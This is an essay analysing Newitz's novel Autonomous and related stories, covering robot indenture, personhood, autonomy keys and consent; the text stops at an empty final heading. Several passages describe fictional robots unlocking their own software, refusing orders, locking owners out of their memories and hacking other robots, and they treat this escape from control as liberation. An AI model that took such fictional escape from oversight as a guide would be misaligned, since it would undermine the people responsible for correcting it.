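# Annalee Newitz's novel Autonomous: robot indenture, personhood and consent

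## The novel, its plot and its origin

*Autonomous* is a science fiction novel by the American journalist Annalee Newitz. Tor Books published it on 19 September 2017, and it was Newitz's first novel after several books of nonfiction. The story takes place in 2144, when robots with human-level minds, which the novel calls bots, have legal rights, but companies and governments may still own them for a term of years. This ownership is called indenture, and it applies to humans too. The chapters alternate between Jack Chen, who makes illegal copies of patented drugs, and Paladin, a military robot ordered to find her.

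In this future a few large economic coalitions do most of what nation-states used to do. Niall Harrison, reviewing the book for Strange Horizons in 2017, lists the main ones as the African Federation, the Asian Union, the Eurozone and the Free Trade Zone, which covers most of North America. Patents on medicines outlast a human life. People who cannot pay for patented drugs stay too ill or too slow for the good jobs, and their children often end up indentured. An armed body, the International Property Coalition (IPC), enforces the patents across borders.

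### The characters

Jack is a free woman and an outlaw who trained as a synthetic biologist. About thirty years before the main action, she and Krish Patel, then her partner, ran The Bilious Pills, an anti-patent archive and protest group named after the first medicine patented in the United States. Jack went to jail for a few months for conspiracy to commit property damage, then fled to Casablanca and became a smuggler. Krish stayed within the law and runs the Free Lab in Saskatoon, where almost anyone with an interesting idea may use the equipment and nobody patents the results. But the big companies recruit there, and much of the lab's open work ends up in their patents.

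Threezed is an indentured human. His name comes from the last two characters of the number branded on his neck, a three and a Z. Medea Cohen, called Med, is a robot and medical researcher. She has never been indentured, because the roboticists who made her raised her as their child.

Paladin is three months old when the story begins and has just been indentured to the African Federation, which also keeps a key to his memories. The novel refers to "the first day of his indenture to the African Federation", a line quoted in FoAM's reading notes, *Autonomous*. Reviewers often get his owner wrong. Mandelo (2017), in *Degrees of Ownership*, for instance, has him indentured to the IPC, an easy mistake, since the IPC gives him his mission.

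Paladin's human partner, Eliasz, is a free man, but Mandelo writes that he grew up inside the indenture system. In *A Political History of the Future*, Nussbaum (2018) recounts Eliasz's earlier job as an indenture enforcement officer in Las Vegas, where corruption and loopholes often forced him to stand by while traders sold children illegally. He prefers the IPC because it has less red tape, though Nussbaum points out that red tape might also have stopped him from torturing and killing informants.

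### The plot

Jack gives antivirals and gene therapies to people who can't afford them. She pays for this by selling copies of drugs that people take for fun or to get ahead at work, including Zacuity. The pharmaceutical company Zaxy makes Zacuity, and large employers give it to their staff. A worker puts the pill under the tongue, and work starts to feel good. Finishing a task brings a burst of physical pleasure so strong that the worker wants only to start the next one.

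CBY Book Club's *Autonomous* (2017), a promotional post, reprints the scene in which Jack recalls how she came to sell the drug. An engineer at Quick Build Wares, a Vancouver company, gave her a sample before it was on the market. Its structure looked much like dozens of other alertness drugs, a new plague was crossing the Pacific, and she needed cash quickly. So she skipped the testing she had always done on her own products and sold thousands of doses across the Free Trade Zone. Zaxy had released no clinical trial data that might have warned her.

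When the novel opens, in July 2144, Jack is aboard her submarine in the Arctic, reading about a student in Calgary who seems to be addicted to homework. She hears someone in the hold, finds a thief there and kills him with a thrown knife. She then takes charge of his robot, Threezed, who is battered and looks like a teenage boy. She realizes that Threezed is a human being only later, when she sees him asleep.

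In chapter three of Newitz's *Autonomous* (2017), which Tor's website ran as an excerpt, Jack compares her copy of Zacuity with Zaxy's original. The copy is perfect, so the fault must lie in Zaxy's recipe. She takes the drug apart and finds four molecules that act on genes related to addiction. International law forbids addictive mechanisms in productivity drugs, but Zaxy has reason to think nobody will notice, because it is releasing Zacuity slowly to companies that can keep any addiction in check, and the eventual price will limit the drug to people with excellent medical care. Nussbaum adds that Zaxy is counting on employers to value the extra output too much to complain. Jack's customers have no such medical care and no fixed dose. They repeat one task until they lose their minds or die, and according to the publisher's description, trains crash and New York City floods as a result.

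Paladin's half of the novel begins in the North African desert. In the chapter that Science Friday published as *A Robot Trains For War*, he is on a training exercise when a hidden sniper shoots off his arm. The sniper is Lee, his botadmin, the technician who can read and edit his mind. Lee apologises cheerfully and prints a new arm. At the next briefing, an IPC liaison shows Paladin and Eliasz a video of patients strapped to hospital beds and tells them to trace the pirated drug to its source. He says people are dying, and he dwells on what Zaxy stands to lose if the public learns that the drug is Zacuity. Eliasz thinks Jack is a terrorist and asks Paladin whether he agrees. Paladin has almost nothing to base an opinion on, but he says yes because he wants to understand Eliasz and cannot see how to say no to him.

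They follow leads to Iqaluit, in the Canadian Arctic, and then go undercover in Casablanca. Eliasz is attracted to Paladin and ashamed of it, because he thinks of the robot as male. Paladin's body contains a dead soldier's brain, which does little more than help the robot recognise faces, but Eliasz believes that it must be who Paladin really is. The novel calls Paladin "he" until Eliasz learns that the soldier was a woman and asks to say "she" instead. Paladin, who has no gender, agrees, and the narration also switches to "she".

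Eliasz and Paladin become lovers, then separate for a time. He goes to Las Vegas and she goes to Vancouver, where she has to pass as one of the free robots there. For that she receives a temporary autonomy key, the code that lets a bot inspect and change its own programs. Late in the hunt she kills a human, which frees Actin, a robot graduate student whose thesis adviser had been holding him captive. Splice Today's *Annalee Newitz's Autonomous is a Success* (2018) singles out this episode.

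Jack, meanwhile, has gone south with Threezed to ask Krish for help. In Yellowknife they meet Med, who has been investigating the Zacuity cases on her own, and she joins them at the Free Lab. There they develop a cure and call it Retcon, short for "retroactive continuity", a term from serial fiction for rewriting a story's past events. The drug does something similar to a brain, altering neurons so that they avoid the memory of Zacuity's reward and linking the time before the addiction directly to the present. In the passages that FoAM transcribes, the craving shrivels while new dopamine receptors grow, and these respond to all kinds of ordinary pleasures. Retcon also has a comic side effect, which is that Quick Build employees who take it no longer want to work there and would rather go cycling, play with their children and write software for themselves.

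Eliasz and Paladin reach the laboratory. Eliasz tortures Krish until he learns that Jack is in Moose Jaw, a small city to the south, and then kills him. A trap Jack has set holds the agents off until Med and Threezed arrive. The fight leaves Paladin badly damaged, and Eliasz has a chance to shoot Jack but goes back for Paladin instead. Newitz describes the decision in lines that Harrison quotes in Strange Horizons: "He had a choice. Or maybe he didn't."

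The authorities presume Jack dead, which leaves her free to go back to her projects. Threezed enrols in college and finds his first job as a free man. Paladin has lost the use of the human brain and can no longer read human faces. Eliasz buys out her contract and releases her. The two quit the IPC and leave for Mars, where a human and a robot can live together with less trouble.

Med publishes Retcon, and it becomes a widely used treatment. Zaxy escapes blame. The company forces the withdrawal of the paper that accused it of deliberately making an addictive drug, and it persuades the public that the street drug was not Zacuity. Mandelo puts the deaths in the hundreds and calls the outcome a Pyrrhic victory, which seems right because neither the patent laws nor the indenture laws have changed by the end of the novel.

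### Where the book came from

Newitz wrote about science and technology for years before trying a novel. They earned a doctorate in English and American studies at Berkeley, became a journalist, and in 2008 founded io9, a website about science and science fiction, which they edited until 2015.

The patent half of the story has the earlier origin. In *Annalee Newitz*, a 2017 Lightspeed interview, Newitz dates their anger about patents to 2004, when they worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and helped with a project to challenge overly broad patents. They saw how companies could use patents to intimidate small businesses and garage inventors. They also learned how drug companies file secondary patents to keep a medicine from becoming a cheap generic. They started the novel in 2010.

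Newitz questioned experts on synthetic biology, neuroscience, addiction, patent law and robotics to prepare for *Autonomous*. They described this research in HuffPost's *The Price of Freedom*, an interview from the year of publication. The idea of a drug that makes people obsessed with work owes something to Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky*. For the politics of *Autonomous*, Newitz asked an economist friend how people might realistically lose their rights. As Newitz recalled to Worthington (2026), in *Robot Futures with Annalee Newitz*, the friend answered that a right to live where one likes, or even to own oneself, is historically unusual. "I just took all those rights away from my characters," Newitz said.

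Newitz has explained Paladin in two ways, one of which concerns his body. In a note to readers in Gizmodo's *An Exclusive Excerpt From io9 Co-Founder Annalee Newitz's New Novel, Autonomous*, they describe visiting a seismology laboratory at Berkeley, where huge actuators wrench pieces of buildings and bridges around to simulate an earthquake. Newitz wondered what it would be like to have actuators for arms and legs, and whether grit in the joints would hurt. It does hurt Paladin, who first appears in the novel with sand under his shell and aching actuators.

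The other explanation, which Newitz gave Lightspeed, is about control. Newitz wanted to show what could happen if people followed a proposal that "Elon Musk and his friends" had made in an open letter about AI. As Newitz put it, the proposal was to build AI so that "we control their every move and thought".

Newitz did not name the letter, but it was probably the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which Musk signed along with thousands of others, many of them leading AI researchers. The institute's page is now dated October 2015, but the institute's own notice of the letter (Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015) and a copy of the text (CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015) are both dated 11 January. Four days later Musk announced a gift of 10 million dollars for research along the lines of the letter,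 according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. George Dvorsky, a contributing editor at io9, also signed the letter, so Newitz very likely knew of it at the time.

The letter's wording is much milder than Newitz's paraphrase. The signatories recommend more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", in fields from computer security to law and philosophy. Their closest statement to Newitz's version is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They do not mention controlling thoughts or discuss whether an AI system might have wishes of its own.

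Newitz was probably reacting to that silence. The letter's demand is innocuous for a tool but amounts to servitude for a mind like Paladin's, and a reader already thinking of such a mind will read the sentence as Newitz did. Newitz may also have been conflating the letter with other things Musk had said. In the HuffPost interview, Newitz criticizes Musk's public warnings that AI needs extreme limits to stop it from destroying humanity, which Newitz calls "preemptive enslavement".

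The letter cannot have inspired the book, because Newitz had begun writing about five years before it appeared. It may have helped Newitz refine a later draft, or only given them a quick way to explain the finished novel in 2017. The history of the title suggests that freedom became a prominent theme late in the writing. Newitz told HuffPost that the working title was *Pirate vs. Robot*, that they later considered *The Addictions*, and that they thought of *Autonomous* only near the end of the revisions. They had not planned for everything in the story to lead back to freedom.

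Newitz did not mean the robots as a forecast. In 2017, Newitz told Lightspeed that they had "cheated" with the date. They did not believe anyone could build human-equivalent AI within a hundred years, because people barely understand their own brains, but they would not rule it out.

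## Indenture and personhood: how the novel's law lets persons be owned

Newitz told Wolf, in *Annalee Newitz, "Autonomous" (Tor, 2017)*, that they wanted to "tweak" the science fiction cliché in which humans build robots as slaves and the robots rise up and enslave humanity. In *Autonomous*, robots win human rights in court, and humans then treat that victory as a reason to enslave each other.

### How the law came about

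Paladin reads the history of indenture in a short passage that FoAM transcribes. Thinking robots appeared in the 2050s, and the IPC held its early meetings soon afterwards. IPC law let a company offset the cost of building a robot by keeping it for up to ten years. A series of court cases then established human rights for artificial beings with human-level intelligence or better, but the companies did not have to release anyone. Many governments and coalitions passed laws, later called the Human Rights Indenture Laws, that set out the rights of indentured robots. After a decade of court battles, these laws also gave humans the right to become indentured.

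Companies already owned robots when the courts recognized them as persons, and the new laws regulated that ownership instead of abolishing it. Newitz told the physicist and podcast host Sean Carroll that in the novel's world the IPC has replaced the United Nations, and that people think of human rights in terms of property.

By 2144 nearly every city and economic zone has some form of human indenture. Las Vegas has domed complexes that do little except process, train and contract out people, and each market there specialises in a type of worker, such as gardeners or bookkeepers. Some people enter the system through debt and others to pay for an education (Stoddard, 2018, *Annalee Newitz's Autonomous explores A.I. rights, intellectual property, debt in social satire*). Most coalitions still outlaw indenture from birth, but Harrison notes in *Strange Horizons* that many of them ignore violations,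 and selling a small child can be legal.

The passage does not explain how robots came to demand rights. Newitz covered that in *Drones Don't Kill People*, a short story published in Lightspeed and written while they were revising the novel. They have described it as the birth of the robot civil rights movement.

The narrator is one of five assassin drones that an American company, LOLWeb, licenses to a Turkish security firm. In Istanbul in 2089, the drones shoot a professor, his wife and their two children during a card game. They have no feelings about this, but the video keeps turning up in their memories however often they overwrite it. Four years later, idle on a desert posting in Central Asia, they look for a fix on a hobbyists' forum and find instructions for unlocking a drone, which gives it control of its own software. The five unlock themselves and install a researcher's program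 for weighing how a choice will affect others, and then feel ambivalent about an order for the first time.

By 2097 LOLWeb has sold the drones to a security contractor run by the Russian mafia, which wants them to kill a politician in Budapest. They refuse. On 23 October, the anniversary of the Hungarian revolution of 1956, they march on parliament, chanting that drones don't kill people and announcing "we will no longer be slaves". The police open fire. In Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, Newitz traces the story to the anti-war movements of the 1960s, which Newitz heard about from adults while growing up. The drones do protest like conscripts, and they mainly want to stop killing for other people.

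The story's dates don't fit easily with the novel's. Robots have existed since the 2050s, yet in 2097 their owners still license and sell them like any other equipment. If both accounts hold, the court rulings, the indenture laws and the ten years of litigation about humans must all have happened in the 47 years before the novel opens. Newitz also doesn't explain how a protest against killing turned into a legal test of intelligence.

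### The cost argument

People in the novel justify robot indenture by what robots cost. Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Building a bot costs its maker a lot of money.
2. Whoever pays to make a being may recover the price from that being's labour.
3. Owning the bot for up to ten years is a fair way to recover it.
4. So the maker may own the bot for up to ten years.

Robot indenture is troubling first because it assumes that a being owes the price of its own creation. A debt normally binds someone who agreed to borrow, but Paladin did not exist when his makers spent the money, so he could not have agreed. In *Degrees of Ownership*, Mandelo describes him as earning out "the contract generated by their creation", which is a strange sort of contract because Paladin was already bound by it when he came into being.

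As Nussbaum summarizes the official reasoning, a manufacturer takes on a financial burden that humans do not take on when they create a child. But parents also pay for years of food, housing and schooling, and that does not make them their children's owners.

A defender of the system could answer that people have children anyway, whereas no company would build bots without a return. Political commentators in the novel say much the same: "No such incentive was required for humans to make other humans." This is a better argument, but it concerns how to get bots built rather than what a bot owes. Fewer bots may well exist without indenture, but that doesn't mean the maker owns them, just as a couple who had a child purely for its labour would not own the child. A bot could also repay a fixed sum while choosing its own employer, an option nobody considers in the passages on indenture.

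The ten-year limit does not follow from the cost either. The lawmakers considered ten years "more than enough time" to make the owner's investment worthwhile, which implies that the bot goes on working after it has paid for itself.

Newitz does not think the cost of developing a human-equivalent intelligence justifies owning it. They told Worthington that if a corporation developed and owned such an intelligence, the result would be "a new group of slaves".

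### The equality argument

Humans lost their protection through a different piece of reasoning, which the novel puts as a question: "After all, if human-equivalent beings could be indentured, why not humans themselves?" It has two premises:

1. Human-equivalent beings and humans have the same rights.
2. The law allows the indenture of human-equivalent beings.
3. So the law should allow the indenture of humans.

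The equality of bots and humans also supports the opposite conclusion. If nobody may own a human, and bots have the same rights as humans, then nobody may own a bot. Equality requires only that the law treat the two alike, which it could do by freeing the robots. The lawmakers instead extended indenture to humans because they took robot indenture as settled and human freedom as open to revision. Harrison calls the outcome a perversion of the concept of equality.

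The argument is also wrong that bots have a "right" to indenture, because a bot's maker imposes indenture on it before it can object. The human equivalent would be indenture from birth, which most coalitions forbid, at least on paper. Adult humans have a legal power to sell themselves that bots never had.

The novel's opponents of human indenture fill entire text repositories with their case, but they don't attack the ownership of bots. They argue that humans are different because "nobody paid to make them", while bots cost money and therefore need a period of indenture. They answer the equality argument by accepting that cost justifies indenturing bots. This reasoning protects even humans poorly, because an indenture school that buys a toddler, then feeds and trains the child for years, can also claim to be owed money.

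### Who counts as a person

Both arguments assume that bots are persons, but the characters and their author disagree about what makes them so.

The courts judged personhood by intelligence, but Paladin believes that his programmed urge to survive is what "defined him as human-equivalent and therefore deserving autonomy". The urge is a poor test of personhood because a mouse also wants to survive, and because a manufacturer could leave it out and sell a highly intelligent bot that would fail the test.

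Newitz prefers a test based on error. In the 2017 interview with Lightspeed, they said a bot is human-equivalent when it can make emotional and ethical mistakes just as humans do. They credited the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, who has studied how learning algorithms pick up their makers' prejudices. Paladin makes mistakes of this kind, falling in love with a torturer and, for most of the book, killing people without asking why. But a judge would struggle to use the test, because they would first have to know that a bot had made an ethical mistake rather than malfunctioned.

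Eliasz thinks Paladin's feelings come from the robot's human brain. He touches the armour over it and says, "Your feelings must be coming from the real you, in here." The bots at the foundry where Paladin was built know better and call the brain an advertising gimmick, meant to make humans think the robot is vulnerable. Nussbaum compares it to a graphics card. Paladin also hears that the brain no more reveals an essential gender than his arm reveals that he is "secretly a squid".

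Larrodera-Arcega (2025) argues in *Transgressing the Code of Desire* that Eliasz repeats an old habit of dividing a person into a valuable mind and a disposable body, then places the mind in the only human part he can find, Paladin's brain. Paladin loses the brain and is still Paladin, so Eliasz is wrong. Nussbaum notes that the brain came from a soldier, indentured to the same owner as Paladin, who died in action before the owner had extracted the full value of her contract. The owner then used her brain as a part for another indentured worker.

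Khan and Anum (2025), in *The Endangered Ideals of Democratic Transhumanism in Annalee Newitz's Autonomous*, apply the bioethicist James Hughes's view that a self-aware being is a person whatever its species, and that nobody may own a person as a thing. Hughes draws on criteria that Mary Anne Warren proposed in 1973, which include consciousness, reasoning and the ability to communicate. Khan and Anum find that Paladin and Threezed both qualify as persons, but that the system degrades their personhood.

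That is true, but a better test would not help either of them. The novel's law already accepts that Paladin is a person, but it does not include Hughes's further principle that nobody may own a person. Nussbaum observes that personhood in this world is "a legal state and not a biological one", and a legislature can attach whatever consequences it likes to a legal state.

### Three lives under the law

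Paladin's indenture should end after ten years, but he expects to wait perhaps twenty and thinks he will more likely die first. According to Nussbaum, most owners stretch the term, and few bots live long enough to become autonomous. Owners have good reason to keep a bot because, as another of the Federation's robots explains, moving an existing bot into a new body is easier than making a new one. The bots also can't easily complain. Non-disclosure agreements and social convention keep the indentured from posting on the public net, and so few military bots become free that they have left little advice. Paladin eventually gets out because Eliasz can afford to buy the contract, not because of the ten-year limit.

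Being owned also affects what a person can think. Newitz told Recursor.tv, in *Sci-fi Author Annalee Newitz*, that they wanted to treat being property as a psychological experience that controls which ideas the owned person encounters.

Threezed's mother sold him when he was five. Khan and Anum quote the online journal he later keeps as SlaveBoy, where he describes how his indenture school went bankrupt and sold all the children's contracts. His contract went to an engineering shop that developed turbines. In the third chapter, Jack reflects that bots can at least earn their way out and receive an upgrade, while "no autonomy key" could undo a childhood like Threezed's. Paladin's prospects show that she is too optimistic about the bots, but she is right that nobody can reprogram Threezed.

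The death of his owner does not free Threezed in practice, because he has no franchise. Newitz explained to Carroll that residents pay a city an entry fee and then a yearly fee for the right to live and work there, along with schooling, health care and emergency services. Larrodera-Arcega points out that a runaway without a franchise or work experience cannot find a job and will probably fall back into indenture and prostitution. Jack offers to buy Threezed a basic package for Saskatoon, with a cheap upgrade if he wants to move elsewhere in the Free Trade Zone. Her own business franchise is valid in five coalitions.

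Franchises also explain why adults use their right to sell themselves. Newitz told Carroll that people who cannot pay to belong anywhere must "die or become indentured." Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of consent.

Some groups must be more exposed to indenture than others, but Newitz says little about which. El-Mohtar, in *In A Future Ruled By Big Pharma, A Robot Tentatively Explores Freedom*, found only one mention of indigenous people, when Jack remembers high school friends who vanished into "cultural enrichment" contracts in the North. El-Mohtar reads this as a disturbing reversal of Canada's residential schools, which took indigenous children from their families, and wishes Newitz had gone further. The complaint is fair, because the book is about property and set largely in Canada, where indigenous people have resisted other people's ideas of property for centuries.

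Med has none of these problems. She tells Threezed and Jack that manufacturers usually switch a bot on ready for a specific task, often with no intention of letting it become autonomous. Her makers belong to a school of roboticists who think a successful free bot needs relatives and a childhood, so a laboratory paid to create her and claimed nothing in return. Her case counts against the view that bots must be owned.

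Although Med is free, people still doubt that her beliefs are her own. Newitz told Lightspeed that humans often ask free robots whether someone programmed them to believe something or is secretly controlling them. Newitz guesses that Med has often been told her opinions might not "count" because she formed them with programs. This doubt is unfair, since humans get their beliefs from families and cultures they did not choose. Newitz thinks humans find it harder to change their beliefs than free bots do, because a free bot can edit its programs.

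### Patents, indenture and the present

Krish compares the patent system to indenture. Jack thinks this is "kind of a stretch", though she admits patents push poor families into indenture.

Patents and indenture also have the same justification. Each gives whoever paid for a new thing a temporary monopoly so that the investment will pay off. In practice, patents outlast a human life and indentures run past their ten-year term. Unlike a patent, which restricts what other people may copy, an indenture restricts the indentured person. Jack wonders what piracy would look like in the indenture system. The drones of Budapest, who freed themselves with instructions from a forum, are a plausible example.

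Newitz intended Jack and Eliasz to have complementary blind spots. Jack knows that patents kill people but is, as Newitz told Lightspeed, "kind of clueless" about indenture, while Eliasz has seen what indenture does but doesn't understand the harm of patents. Stoddard, writing for a libertarian society, concludes from both the patent and indenture plots that some so-called property rights may be unjust.

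Critics have found the patent half harder to believe. Harrison's main objection is that the poor in this world vastly outnumber the rich, so at some point a company would earn more by charging many people a little than a few people a lot. Yet nobody except Jack and her friends sells to them. Zaxy has a motive for keeping Zacuity expensive, since wide use would reveal that it is addictive, but this does not explain the price of antivirals. Harrison also doubts that a company could hide side effects by withholding trial data when patients everywhere could compare their experiences online.

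He finds it odder still that nobody in the novel laments the lack of a system for pooling health care costs. Newitz's account of franchises makes this stranger, because a city that provides health care for a yearly fee already pools costs among those who can pay, and Jack's radical friends would only have to ask that everyone be included.

El-Mohtar had trouble with the legal vocabulary. She read terms such as "prior art" as *Star Trek* technobabble, and felt that the less she knew about intellectual property, the more she would enjoy the book. In patent law, prior art is earlier work that can show an invention is not new. Nussbaum suspects that the economy "wouldn't hold water" if anyone tried to work it out. She does not say which part would fail, but one puzzle is why employers still want so many indentured humans when they can make bots.

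These objections weaken the novel more as a forecast than as a comment on the present. Mandelo sees indenture as a logical evolution of wage labour and the drug patents as a logical extension of today's, and finds the book frightening because it is "too close to home". Nussbaum stresses that humans in the novel must behave more like machines to compete with them, and that rights which look permanent can disappear. Vint's *Biopolitical Futures in Twenty-First-Century Speculative Fiction* (2021) places the novel in a wider argument about biotechnology turning life into capital. Larrodera-Arcega quotes Vint's description of work in this world as either indenture to a corporation or ownership of a franchise, and adds in the chapter "Indenture Rights for All" (2025) that Jack's early mistake of taking Threezed for a bot ties his exploitation to Paladin's from the start.

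Unlike an indentured worker, a wage worker can quit, but how much that freedom matters depends on what happens to people who do. The franchise most resembles ordinary life in this respect. Newitz told Carroll that they had been thinking of their own years as a humanities graduate student, paying a university for the right to work there, an arrangement Carroll said academics prefer to call an apprenticeship.

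## Autonomy and consent when loyalty is programmed

The bots in *Autonomous* use "autonomy" in a narrow, technical sense to mean access to one's own mind. Newitz told Lightspeed that it works like a password, giving a robot root access to its own consciousness. Root access is the level of control that lets an administrator read, change or delete anything on a computer. Newitz compares the change to growing up, when children who believed more or less everything their parents said become young adults who look for other sources and begin to question what they have heard.

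### What Paladin can see

In a line that FoAM transcribes, Paladin is "a user of his own consciousness" without "owner privileges" until he gets a key, so he feels many things without knowing why. He knows that his mind contains programs he cannot reach and that they are meant to make him loyal, but he can't tell how much of what he feels they explain. Bureau 42's *Novel Review* quotes a passage in which Paladin has just replayed, for the 716th time, a memory of Eliasz denying that he is gay, and wonders whether loyalty programs would also make him care this much about small changes in Eliasz's body. Elsewhere he feels sure that one of his wishes is a "true desire" and not an indenture algorithm, but he cannot check.

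The temporary key that Paladin receives for her undercover work in Vancouver lets her examine her own programs. Larrodera-Arcega quotes the passage in which she finds that a program named gdoggie guides her reactions to Eliasz. She also finds a buggy app, masterluv, and a huge block of code, objeta, which seems to trigger her desire and love for him. Newitz told Lightspeed that botadmins have a terrible sense of humour when naming such things. Gdoggie is presumably short for "good doggie", and objeta looks like a pun on *objet a*, the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's term for the thing that sets off desire.

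Paladin then reopens her memories one by one and saves each with a note of the programs that shaped it. She still has feelings for Eliasz. Larrodera-Arcega argues that some of these feelings were never part of the code, such as her response when he looks at her or calls her "buddy".

Paladin's autonomy key will expire, and it does not give her full control of her memories. Her owner, the African Federation, keeps its own copy of the key that decrypts them, so if she rebels, the next synchronisation could erase her past, including everything she has just learned about gdoggie.

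Paladin locks the Federation out only after Eliasz buys out her contract, using software she installed herself to generate a new encryption key. In the silence that follows, she decides that autonomy is more than root access and is also "a sense of privacy". In *Autonomous (2017)*, a review on the site Robotics Through Science Fiction, Robin Murphy (2018) takes this as Paladin's final definition. It improves on root access alone, because a robot whose owner also has access only shares control of her mind. "Privacy" is almost too mild a word, though, since the Federation could rewrite her memories as well as read them.

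Neither definition explains why a bot would want to use the key. In *Book Review* (2026), on the blog Writer of Minds, a reviewer who signs as Jenny asks which part of Paladin decides what to switch off, and why nobody designed that part to like gdoggie. Jenny suggests, though the book does not say so, that Paladin's basic intelligence may have come from more human data than anyone could curate, as a large language model's does, and absorbed the usual human preference for freedom. The loyalty apps would have come later, like the training on human ratings that makes a language model more agreeable.

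This is a plausible origin for the wish to be free. It fits the loyalty apps less well, because training on human ratings changes a language model's weights, the numbers that hold everything it has learned, rather than adding the filter Jenny supposes. A bot trained into loyalty that way would have no gdoggie file to turn off, and root access would help it much less.

### Robots who turn freedom down

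Bug, a robot activist, offers to get a key for Actin, the captive graduate student whom Paladin frees. Actin does not want one and would rather find a new adviser and finish his thesis. In the argument that follows, which Splice Today recounts most fully, Bug demands to know whether he really wants that or whether it is just his programming. Actin replies that nobody could answer such a question. He can't tell the two apart, he doesn't really believe in consciousness, and even with a key he would still have a program and still need meaningful work.

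Actin is right that an autonomy key would not leave him free of programs. But Paladin couldn't tell her wishes from her programming either until she had a key and could look at her own programs. Actin also doesn't have to choose between freedom and his work. A free robot can write a thesis, and an adviser would find it harder to hold a robot captive if it didn't have to obey. Actin should also be a little suspicious of his devotion to his work, since Zaxy sells a pill that produces the same feeling in humans.

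Bug's question has its own weakness. If Bug puts every refusal down to programming, nothing Actin says can count as a refusal.

Newitz's short story *The Blue Fairy's Manifesto*, first published in the 2018 anthology *Robots vs Fairies* and later in *Lightspeed*, is about this problem. RealBoy is a four-armed robot who assembles toys in a factory. A small drone called the Blue Fairy breaks into his mind through a security flaw and gives him root access without asking. RealBoy asks why he had no choice. "You were programmed to say no," the drone answers. He asks whether it would still treat his no as a yes now, and it tells him he can always order a factory reset.

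The Blue Fairy next tries to install its political beliefs in RealBoy. He has already repaired the flaw, so he runs the drone's programs in a sandbox, where they cannot alter the rest of his mind. They fill him with a sense of injustice and a hope that robots will one day belong to nobody. He is certain that, outside the sandbox, they would have made him inject the same code into every robot in the factory. He ties the drone up in a net, wakes the robot at the next bench and asks whether it would like to know how to make legs like his. When it says yes, he also gives it the code to unlock itself and advises it to sandbox anything the Blue Fairy offers.

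In the short review *"The Blue Fairy's Manifesto" by Annalee Newitz*, Susan T. sees RealBoy as favouring choice and the drone as a propagandist looking for short cuts. This reading fits the second break-in, but the first is harder to judge, since RealBoy can question his unlocking only because it has happened. His own method has a similar problem. The robot he wakes is still locked when it agrees, so its agreement is worth no more than a refusal would have been. RealBoy partly sees this, and he finds it increasingly hard to tell gifts from coercion.

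The best defence of the first break-in is that root access left RealBoy's wishes unchanged and let him examine them, whereas the political programs would have replaced them. That defence would not justify Bug forcing a key on Actin, who already knows what a key is and has explained why he doesn't want one.

In the story, RealBoy also mentions cities where robots can earn their unlocking with ten years of labour. The Blue Fairy is disgusted and says no human would ever become a slave in order to be free. This is ironic for anyone who has read the novel, where humans in Las Vegas are doing so by 2144.

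### Programs in humans

Newitz told Lightspeed that humans are as easy to program as robots, through culture, stereotypes or drugs, and that humans can't easily get rid of a trauma.

The comparison fits Zacuity best, because there a company changes what workers want so that someone else can profit. Families and cultures also shape what people want, but they rarely do it to meet a customer's requirements. Threezed's indenture school falls in between, since its managers trained children to be submissive for future owners.

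Retcon is the closest thing the humans have to an autonomy key, but it removes the Quick Build employees' love of the job without letting them examine it. Larrodera-Arcega writes that long-term users feel physical revulsion at anything connected with their old work. They may well be better off, but they chose neither the old feeling nor the new one.

### Four conditions of consent

Splice Today's reviewer writes that without autonomy there is "no consent, only power". But full consent has four conditions, and a person can meet some without the others. The person must be able to refuse, know what shapes their wishes, have wishes that the other party's side did not install, and lose nothing by refusing. Few human couples meet all four perfectly, so the answers below are matters of degree.

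| | Able to refuse | Knows what shapes the wish | Other side did not install it | Loses nothing by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paladin before the key | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Paladin with the temporary key | Yes, for a while | Yes | No | No |
| Paladin after release | Yes | Yes | Partly | Nearly |
| Threezed with Jack | In theory | Mostly | Mostly | No |

Before Paladin receives the autonomy key, a program called gdoggie makes the robot follow orders, and it is unclear whether Paladin could turn Eliasz down. Larrodera-Arcega says Eliasz uses his position as Paladin's mentor to touch the robot without asking, while Harrison and Mandelo both credit him with asking permission. They seem to have different scenes in mind. Eliasz doesn't ask when he runs his hands over Paladin's guns at the shooting range, but he does ask before he starts calling Paladin "she". Asking achieves little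 when software pushes the answer towards yes. Eliasz didn't write the software, but he benefits from it, and Larrodera-Arcega thinks he is dimly aware of this.

With the key, Paladin can see the software and could refuse the man she works with. But she will soon be an indentured soldier again, with an owner who can edit her memories, and if she refused him she would still have to work beside him.

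Her release removes most of that burden, but Eliasz, her lover, paid for her freedom after she had lost the part of her that reads faces. Gratitude can make refusal hard, as it may for Threezed, who first offers Jack sex to "repay" her for rescuing him. In Eliasz's favour, he gives up the contract once he has bought it, which Mandelo thinks leaves Paladin free to make her own choices about the relationship.

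The conditions apply to Eliasz as well, and he doesn't meet them all. Someone had drugged him in Casablanca on the night he and Paladin first had sex. He also doesn't realize how much Paladin can sense. In the shooting range scene, which Harrison quotes, Paladin can sense every change in his body but decides to let him believe otherwise. But nobody owns Eliasz, and he is free to leave.

Threezed's position is almost the reverse of Paladin's. He has no hidden programs, and his journal is clear about what people have done to him. Whatever training he had came from his school and his earlier owners, not from Jack. His consent is doubtful because he is a runaway with no franchise and no protector but Jack. When Jack asks whether he is sure, Threezed bows his head in "an ambiguous gesture of obedience and consent". Harrison thinks Eliasz treats Paladin better than Jack treats Threezed, partly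 because Eliasz asks permission, but Jack asks too.

Nussbaum is harder on Jack, who she thinks clearly knows that Threezed is seducing her to secure his place. Later Jack squirms when an old friend treats an indentured nanny like furniture, and Nussbaum remarks that Jack is in no position to judge. Jenny complains instead that Jack enjoys Threezed's company and then works hard to get rid of him. Getting rid of him may be unkind, but a happy romance between them would have depended on his having nowhere else to go.

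Harrison's best observation is that Jack wants to believe Threezed loves having sex with her. When she kisses him, she decides that his response feels "sloppy and real". Threezed writes in his journal that every master loves sex with a slave, but he doesn't mention this wish. Paladin's software serves the same wish. Gdoggie would be enough to secure obedience, and masterluv and objeta are there to make the robot's devotion sincere.

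### "He" and "she"

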